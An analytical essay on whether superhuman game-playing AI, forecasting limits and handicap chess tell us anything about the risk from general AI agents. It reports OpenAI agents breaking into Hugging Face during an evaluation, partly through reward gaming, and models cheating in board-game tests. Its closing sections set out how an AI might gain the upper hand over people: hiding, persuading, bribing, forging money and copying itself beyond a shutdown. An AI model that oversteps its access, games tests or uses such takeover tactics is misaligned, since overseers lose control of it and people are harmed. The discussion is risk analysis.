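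The AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that a game's world is small. A tiny program can store a Go board and work out exactly what each move does to it, so a network the size of a human brain would be mostly wasted on predicting it. A general agent needs a model of a world that is far bigger, partly unknown and partly random, and it has to run that model for every future it considers. If a large model took one minute to simulate a company's next month, running 1,600 simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did before each training move, would take more than a day, and many of the simulated months would be wrong.

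Another participant in the discussion objected that the consequences of simple rules can be very hard to work out. Modern encryption has a short mathematical description, yet even a superintelligence might never read a well-encrypted message. In Go, a small network could struggle to tell whether a long group winding across the board has just been captured. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups supports this objection. Cannell answered that he had meant only the rules. He pointed to a real difference, since a game-playing program gets an exact model of its world that takes little compute to run, and a general agent doesn't.

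### What remains without the games

If Hanson, Cannell and Domingos are right, AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence that a general AI would be dangerous, but that does not make it evidence that one would be safe. Similarly, a hospital that finds a fault in a blood test should ignore a patient's positive result, but it still does not know whether the patient is healthy.

The evidence then has to come from general agents, and some of it is already worrying. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and we can learn from that incident without an analogy with chess.

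Parts of the argument also look weaker now. In 2017 Hanson estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. A reader who mostly agreed with him said he would change his mind if a long series of AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. Language models come close to meeting that condition. With more data and computation, one broad family of networks has gone from completing sentences to proving theorems and doing paid freelance work. Harnesses add some of the complexity that Hanson expected, but GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 with little more than a way to keep its own reasoning.

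Hanson's claim that no team would get far ahead seems to have held up better. By December 2026, Google's best model was close behind OpenAI's on the same test. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that a single system will overpower all the others, but several companies' systems could still share the same fault.

### Champions that never hurt anyone

Optimists argue that if strategic skill naturally brought a drive for power or survival, somebody should have seen a trace of it in game-playing AI by now. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion almost thirty years ago, and developers have since built superhuman players of chess, shogi, Go and several other games, training many of them only to win. Some of these games reward deception. DeepNash bluffed at Stratego, and the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days, according to Quanta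 Magazine. Barak and Edelman make a similar comparison with pocket calculators, which outdo everyone at arithmetic without making anyone fear a takeover, although they list reasons why game-playing AI is more concerning.

Bayes' rule shows how much this record is worth. Let D be the view that training a strong strategist tends to produce a system that would harm people if it had the chance, and N the view that it doesn't. After a harmless record E, the odds between the two are

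P(D | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | N)] × [P(D) / P(N)].

A chess program can only choose legal moves, so it would harm nobody on either view. P(E | D) and P(E | N) are therefore both 1, and observing harmless games, however many, does not change the odds.

Suppose instead that an agent has an email account and access to a company's money. If D predicts that it will do something harmful in 5 per cent of its tasks, and N predicts that it never will, then after 100 harmless tasks the likelihood ratio of D to N is 0.95^100, or about 1 in 170. This is strong evidence for N. The evidence would be weaker if the agent behaved well only because it detected a test, or if the tasks gave it no opportunity to do harm. Even so, 100 such tasks would provide more evidence about D than all the chess games computers have played.

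The champions do refute the claim that every system with superhuman skill at pursuing a goal is dangerous. MIRI doesn't make that claim.

In 2016, in the same month that AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to engage people on Twitter. According to Domingos, Tay learned that racist insults got the most engagement, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Although Tay was a much weaker system than AlphaGo, it could address the public rather than only place stones on a board.

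Optimists can fairly reply that chess engines have become much stronger without becoming more dangerous, so a tight limit on a system's outputs seems to hold at any level of skill. They can also fairly reply that developers could use such limits more widely, for tasks such as predicting the structure of proteins. But these limits don't help with agents that must be able to write and run almost anything to be useful.

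Their other reply cites language models that had the means to misbehave. In CheatBench's board games, some capable models cheated constantly and others never did, so competence alone did not determine whether a model cheated, and training presumably made some of the difference. This is far better evidence for optimism than Stockfish's clean record, because the models that played fairly could have cheated. It is still limited, because playing fairly in the games did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

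### Where the two arguments conflict

An optimist who says that chess is no guide to how general agents will behave can't also cite chess engines as evidence that general agents will be safe. Chess has known rules, a fixed objective and a short list of moves, which make a chess program's skill and its good behaviour equally poor guides to what an agent would do in the open world. The short list of moves is enough to explain why the program is harmless, but no single feature of chess fully explains why it plays so well.

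An optimist can consistently keep both arguments by using the champions only as a counterexample. A single harmless champion disproves the claim that all superhuman systems are dangerous, however unlike the world chess may be. But to predict that an office agent will be harmless, the optimist needs a reason to think that the agent resembles the champion in whatever way made the champion harmless.

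Another view is that games are a good guide to an AI's motives even if they are a poor guide to its skill, because training a system to win teaches it to want only what the training rewards. The forum post on chess bots made this case, arguing that a goal beyond the board could not improve a program's choice of move. But that is true only because nothing outside the board affects which move is best. An agent with access to a company's accounts makes better choices when it pays attention to the outside world, and developers train it to do so.

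Pessimists could make the opposite mistake by treating a chess engine's determination as typical of AI and its harmlessness as an exception. They avoid this inconsistency only because they can identify the feature that makes the engine harmless.

### Short-term tools against long-term planners

The claim that strategy is less useful in the real world than in games does not depend on game-playing AIs having been harmless. Barak and Edelman accept that future AI will far surpass people in many fields, but they doubt that it will have a decisive advantage in the long-range planning a takeover would require.

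They say an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. Winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term goals in their sense, because other people can judge the product on its own merits. Raising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal. It involves many people and extensive planning, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

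They argue that loss of control requires more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. AI with long-term goals would also have to dominate AI without them in several important fields, because otherwise people could use short-term AI to defend themselves. A hostile planner would then face a humanity more capable than today's, with AI systems working as engineers, analysts and security experts.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing companies. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. In the human-led company, an adviser might propose selling a product at a loss to increase market share. The chief executive can understand the reason and check later whether it worked. The AI chief executive might instead choose something like a queen sacrifice, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. Its owners would have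 to follow the plan for years without understanding it. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to that, or that such elaborate plans would work in an unpredictable market.

### Why skill may yield less at longer range

Their main reason is that events become harder to predict the further away they are, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. For example, powerful computer models are most useful for forecasting the weather days or weeks ahead, but nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year much better than by looking up how often it rains at that time of year.

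A small calculation shows why more intelligence need not help. Suppose a shop's weekly sales differ from normal by an amount x, and that 90 per cent of the difference carries over to the next week, plus a random shock ε:

x(t + 1) = 0.9 x(t) + ε.

The best possible forecast of the difference from normal sales h weeks ahead is 0.9^h times today's difference. Compared with predicting normal sales, it cuts the average squared error by a fraction 0.9^(2h), which is 81 per cent one week ahead, 12 per cent at ten weeks and 0.2 per cent at thirty. Even an ideal forecaster has almost no advantage by then, because most of the shocks that will determine sales haven't happened yet.

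Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

These figures are weaker support than the weather example. Among company heads, the average score rises with firm size, from about 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. Selection for charm, ambition or family connections could also hold the average down. And the scores cover only the human range, while the dispute is about systems far outside it.

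### Long-term power from short-term skill

A company can succeed in the long run without predicting that far ahead. A shopkeeper who forecasts each coming week better than the competition doesn't need a five-year plan, because an advantage that adds 1 per cent a week compounds to a factor of about 13 over five years. Similarly, OpenAI Five was usually trained to give weight to rewards only about three minutes ahead, yet it beat the world champions in much longer games.

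Barak and Edelman can answer that the human-led company would have the same short-term tools and so the same weekly advantage. This answer holds if people can get tools as good as the hostile system's, trust them, and act on their advice fast enough. In chess, people managed this only for a time. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. A company may differ from chess, since much of a chief executive's job is deciding which aims matter most.

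One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that gave it a large advantage, so showing that most such strategies fail is not enough. Their best answer is that people could prevent attacks by using AI to write software with a mathematical proof of its security, which would protect against both human criminals and hostile AI, whatever strategy they used.

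The distinction between short-term and long-term goals also provides less protection than they suggest. According to OpenAI, reward gaming contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, and getting a good result on a test is a short-term goal. A short-term goal limits how far ahead a system has reason to plan, but the system could still do harm within that time.

### Reinforcement learning since 2022

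Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on whole tasks in programming, research and tool use. Barak and Edelman's claim that reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is no longer true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists it as one of four drivers of progress that have all kept working, along with training on text, longer reasoning before an answer, and better software around agents.

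This affects another of Barak and Edelman's 2022 arguments, that training on short-term objectives would not usually produce long-term goals. GPT-3, for instance, learned to predict the next word of human text. It could have made its later words very easy to predict by repeating "blah" from the start, though its first few predictions would have been bad. It didn't, because its training never rewarded making one prediction worse to improve later ones. Barak and Edelman similarly expected that an AI programmer rewarded separately for each task would not write a faulty test today to make tomorrow's task easier.

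Reinforcement learning on a long task rewards early sacrifices that pay off later in the same task. For example, an agent might spend an hour building a tool that saves it five hours. The part of the argument about "blah" therefore no longer describes how developers train their strongest agents. The part about the AI programmer may still hold. Studies of reward hacking have found agents that exploit the test they are given, which falls short of giving up reward on one task to gain it on another. Even the longest training tasks are also much shorter than a ten-year corporate strategy.

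Barak and Edelman expected AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives, and the kinds of work that AI has taken on so far fit their expectations quite well. Agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of products that a client can inspect.

### A possible ceiling on forecasting

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is unusual because human limits matter so much there, which lets computers far surpass people. In many other fields, they argue, chance limits performance and trained humans are already close to that limit. They named forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests as two such fields, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, especially humans working in teams with simple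 software. Scott Alexander, who generally disagrees with the pair but had found no decisive way to refute them, calls the forecasting prediction a great test case in his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

The website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual result by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average scores.

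| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A score of −20 means the bots typically assigned about 18 per cent less probability to the actual result than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the shortfall was about 0.3 per cent. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

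ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar rise. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

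Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with how well people forecast then. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, since people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Robert de Neufville, who in 2025 had doubted that language models could compete with the best forecasters, now thinks they are close. He discloses in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that he works with Preseen, a company that builds one of these AI systems.

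Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly surpass trained humans has held so far, since AI has only caught up. A ceiling near the human level would produce a fast rise that stops there, but a system on its way past that level would look the same for a while. In July, Alexander thought another year would give a good idea of which was happening, and two years would give a decisive answer.

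Some evidence favours a ceiling. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than that price, and none beat it significantly after correction for the 527 tests. The AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. However, Astral Codex Ten reports one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and similar systems had started competing for the rest.

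Even if AI forecasting reached a ceiling on accuracy, AI would still have advantages in speed and cost. When Alexander asked a forecasting system whether a new project would halve the number of colds by 2040, the system read 212 sources and answered within five minutes, for $8. A human superforecaster gave a similar answer. An organisation that could consult such a system on every decision might outcompete one that hires human experts for a few big questions a year, even if the system and the experts were equally accurate.

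### Forecasts at different ranges

Most tournament questions resolve within months, but Barak and Edelman's claim concerns the effect of increasing the time range. The few studies that compare ranges have conflicting results.

*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) appears to support them. It used language models to combine the economic forecasts of experts surveyed by the European Central Bank. It reports a clear gain over a simple average one year ahead, particularly for economic growth, but a weaker and often statistically insignificant gain at two years. The study attributes this mainly to the poor quality of the experts' own two-year forecasts, which gave the models less useful information.

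*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the reverse pattern when it compared language models with prediction markets. Several leading models beat the market when the result was still relatively far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached because it absorbed breaking news faster. However, the study's lead-time categories are so fine that one covers only the last three hours, so it is poor evidence about strategies that take years.

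The longest comparison comes from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which gave language models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The models then predicted events between 30 and 210 turns later, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities. They read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading does not explain their errors.

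Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150, then recovered slightly to 0.264 at 210. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would score 0.25. On questions with a numerical answer, the error at 210 turns was nearly five times the error at 30.

Barak and Edelman's prediction compared skilled forecasters with simple rules, so rising error alone does not confirm it. The comparison with 0.25 is closer to their claim, and at long range the models did worse than a very simple rule. But a forecaster who had reached the limit of what anyone could know would match that rule. The models were overconfident, and at the longest ranges, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. Better-calibrated forecasters could correct this, so the test has not yet reached the game's limit on predictability.

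### Forecasting the effects of a decision

A strategist needs to know what will happen if the company does one thing instead of another. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But he reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

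Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. A bad economy might cause the Democrats to win and then persist after the election, so their victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Researchers can't rerun an election to test for this, but they can load a saved game of Freeciv, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues have tried this by giving a civilisation 500 gold or changing its government. They describe these tests as demonstrations, and note that because the game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, skill in it may be a poor guide to skill in worlds with people.

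Forecasting is also only part of running a company. A chief executive has to think of options, persuade people to carry out the chosen one, and notice when a plan has stopped working. Barak and Edelman's contest between two companies would test all of this, but a fair version would take years.

Some parts of the world are also easier to predict than others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. A planner could rely on the steadier trends, keep its options open on everything else and revise its plan every week. Human companies already work this way, and it doesn't require a deep tree of moves and replies.

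Unpredictability is a weak reason for confidence. If nobody can see far ahead in a world of many interacting agents, that undermines forecasts that people will keep control of AI as well as an AI's plans to take control. Forecasters have been particularly bad at predicting AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. The proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came that November.

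## Handicap chess as a model of conflict between humans and AI

Nobody can reliably forecast how a conflict between people and a more capable AI would go, but chess offers a small-scale test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting the game without one or more pieces. A parent who starts without a queen can play seriously against a child and still lose sometimes.

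Writers on AI risk became interested in handicap chess because the usual chess comparison ignores resources. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought the details hardly mattered, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". But the amateur and the grandmaster start with equal pieces, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the world's weapons, factories and power stations.

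*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the value of a head start in chess and concluded that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". It put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 Elo and, following the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, took a pawn to be worth about 200 points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to take 99.7 per cent of the points against it.

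This calculation gives a queen the same value in rating points whoever is playing, but Kaufman has said that the value of a handicap depends heavily on the weaker player. He estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably soon lose a piece by accident.

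### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports a 2023 test against Stockfish 14 at the highest level Lichess offers. An online calculator estimated titotal's strength at about 1100 Elo. Without a handicap, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Pieces Stockfish started without | titotal's extra material | Games | titotal's wins |
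|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | about 50% |
| Rook | 14% | about 50 | about 2% |

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a pawn counts as 1 and a queen as 9, the human starts a queen-odds game with 39 points against 30. After both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the score is 27 to 18, so the human's advantage has grown from 30 to 50 per cent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

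titotal concluded that Miles's argument proves too much, since it would equally imply that Stockfish must beat an amateur at queen odds. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have such an advantage in resources that no amount of intelligence could overcome it. A less intelligent AI that people could control might also help them defeat a more intelligent one that they couldn't. titotal did not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be, but thought it would have to be far more than 30 per cent more people, because generals have often won battles while badly outnumbered.

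### Why Stockfish was a poor test

Readers of the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, pointed out that Stockfish isn't designed to play with a material handicap. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* explained that its developers accept a change only if it passes a series of games between versions of Stockfish. Both sides start those games with all their pieces, so the process doesn't select for playing well without a queen.

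Stockfish also chooses moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would, so it doesn't favour traps that a perfect player would avoid, even against an amateur who would probably fall into them. One reader noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish often moves its king away to delay checkmate, which makes it easier for the opponent to win because the king can no longer help the defence. Another compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends a dangerous recipe to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see the danger.

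Strong human players exploit weaker ones. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen in every game. One reader suggested training an engine on the huge record of online games to predict people's mistakes and try to induce them. Volunteers connected with the Leela project have since built engines like this.

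### The Leela odds bots

The volunteers first used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which tunes the program for a weaker opponent. The network played badly at large handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), it seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and overlooked the pawn weaknesses their absence created.

The volunteers then trained networks for odds games. In training, one side starts without a piece and plays against a network that imitates human players. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each odds network needed only 100,000 to 500,000 games, because training started from a network that already played well. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that an early version scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses at knight odds against the grandmaster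 Aleksandr Lenderman. The best previous result at the same speed was by the engine Komodo, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches with grandmasters.

These bots search, so their results are not evidence about search-free play. But Joshi (2025) found in *Search-contempt* that, at queen odds, extra search of the ordinary kind eventually made them play worse. Against a fixed opponent, the bot won 23 per cent of games when it searched 100 positions per move, 35 per cent at 800 and 25 per cent at 20,000. With a longer search, it found the correct reply to each of its own traps and went back to playing like an ordinary engine in a losing position.

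Joshi's remedy was to stop the search from improving the opponent's replies. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes the share of visits each reply has received. From then on it samples replies with probability

P(reply) = visits to that reply before the freeze / all visits before the freeze.

Suppose Leela is evaluating a trap, and 30 of the first 40 visits go to a natural-looking capture by the opponent while 10 go to the correct defence. Leela's expected score is 0.8 after the capture and 0.05 after the defence. An ordinary search shifts almost all its later visits to the defence, so it scores the trap at about 0.05 and chooses a quiet move worth 0.1. Joshi's search keeps the three-to-one ratio, so it scores the trap at 0.61 and plays it. With this method the bot won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three search lengths, and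 the Leela bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

In March 2025, Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, estimated the Lichess blitz ratings people needed to break even with them. The ratings are for games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. A reader quoted his estimates in the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*.

| Piece Leela starts without | Rating needed to score 50% |
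|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 |
| Rook | 3050 |
| Knight | 3200 |

titotal's blitz rating on the same site was 1200, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen's was 3131. At a slightly faster speed, a survey of games from that March and April put the break-even rating for queen odds at 2767, according to Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. One reader with a rating of about 2100 had beaten Stockfish at rook odds on the first try, but was crushed by the queen-odds Leela in very fast games and became competitive only with a little more time.

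The strongest players have since tested the bots too. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives Nakamura's results, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 challenge that grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won after several other grandmasters failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games against club players and masters.

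| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each human | Result, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | queen | bullet (about a minute) | drawn match |
| Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s per move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | knight | blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Xiong | queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s per move | 14–20 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

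The readers were right that Stockfish was a poor test, since it was unfamiliar with odds positions and did not expect human mistakes. It is hard to say which fault mattered more, because training on odds games familiarised the networks with both the positions and the mistakes. Joshi's comparison changed only the search, so expecting mistakes clearly helps a great deal by itself. The trouble with missing bishops suggests that unfamiliar positions mattered too.

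### How much the clock matters

Most of these games were very fast. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a chess programmer objected that blitz proves nothing because people make too many simple errors at that speed. Kaufman replied that longer games are harder to organise and easier to cheat in, but agreed that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in them. He added that people who lose at full queen odds have usually made a fairly obvious blunder.

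The Jerusalem results suggest a difference of about 600 rating points between blitz and slow chess at rook odds, although the bot itself still moved at blitz speed there. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, rook odds make a fair game for a player with a FIDE rating of about 2400, and knight odds for a player rated about 2600.

Nobody has organised a comparable slow tournament at queen odds. Kaufman puts the break-even point in blitz at about 2350 on the FIDE scale. If slow play lowers it by 600 points at queen odds too, the bot would perform at about 1750. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then score nearly 99 per cent, so the Effective Altruism Forum essay may well be right about grandmasters in slow games. An amateur rated 1100 would score about 2 per cent, so titotal's success at queen odds would disappear even with plenty of time to think.

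Online statistics probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested, and that many copy the bot's fast pace even though they could think for longer.

### What survives of the argument

In chess, a large enough handicap can always overcome a difference in skill. A lone king, for example, cannot give checkmate, however well it moves. One near-beginner, who had played about 15 ordinary games, needed only nine attempts to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. This player had read chess books as a child and knew to keep pieces defended and to exchange them when ahead. The exchanges soon left Leela with so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

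The size of the necessary handicap is much harder to establish. An extra queen was enough for an 1100-rated amateur against Stockfish, but it is not enough for most masters against Leela in blitz, although the rules and the board are the same. A result at odds shows only that one engine failed to overcome a given handicap, and a better engine might overcome a larger one. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* forecasts moderate further gains, perhaps from studying an opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes. So we cannot infer from the experiment how large an advantage in resources would keep people safe from an AI trained to exploit them.

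The bots still depend on human error, because a person with an extra queen wins easily by playing well. But in Jerusalem, nobody who scored below 97 per cent for accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some people who scored above 90 lost. A plan for containing an AI would be similarly vulnerable to small mistakes if it worked only when everyone involved acted almost perfectly.

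### What the chessboard leaves out

titotal recognised that a real conflict would differ from chess in many ways, and readers added others.

| Feature missing from chess | Side it mainly favours |
|---|---|
| Secrecy and choosing when to fight | AI |
| New technology | AI |
| Persuasion, bribery and defection | AI |
| Acting without waiting for a turn | AI |
| Chance | humans, as the less skilled side |
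| Power to change the rules | humans |
| Dependence on human infrastructure | humans |

Secrecy may matter most, because titotal's hopeful case depends on people discovering the AI early. A chess player can see from the first move that there is an opponent and which pieces are missing, but an AI with few resources could cooperate, make allies and gather strength until it expected to win. Secrecy can also protect people, since an AI cannot work out the location of every military submarine by intelligence alone.

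Unlike in chess, where each piece's moves are fixed, a new invention could change what each side's resources can do. This favours whichever side is better at research, although the AI would still need laboratories and factories to build anything. Persuasion could also turn people's own resources against them, whereas chess pieces never change sides. And while a single player commands a whole chess army, humanity consists of rival governments and companies that an AI could play off against each other.

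A chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, so speed gives it little benefit during the opponent's turn. Outside chess, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people could take many actions before anyone responded to the first. Results from blitz games may therefore be a better guide to a conflict that unfolds quickly, and results from slow games to one in which people have months to prepare.

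Chance helps the less skilled side in a single contest, because luck can outweigh a better plan. People can also change the rules of their own institutions. One reader feared that an AI could wreck an economy with forged money, as Germany tried to do to Britain in the Second World War. Another replied that a government could use tax and bank records to restore people's savings, then issue banknotes that are harder to forge.

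Humans' clearest advantage is that an AI needs electricity and computers. Chess pieces need no supplies, but people could cut the power to an AI's data centre or, in titotal's example, fire a missile at it. This advantage shrinks if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere or if people depend on it too much to switch it off.
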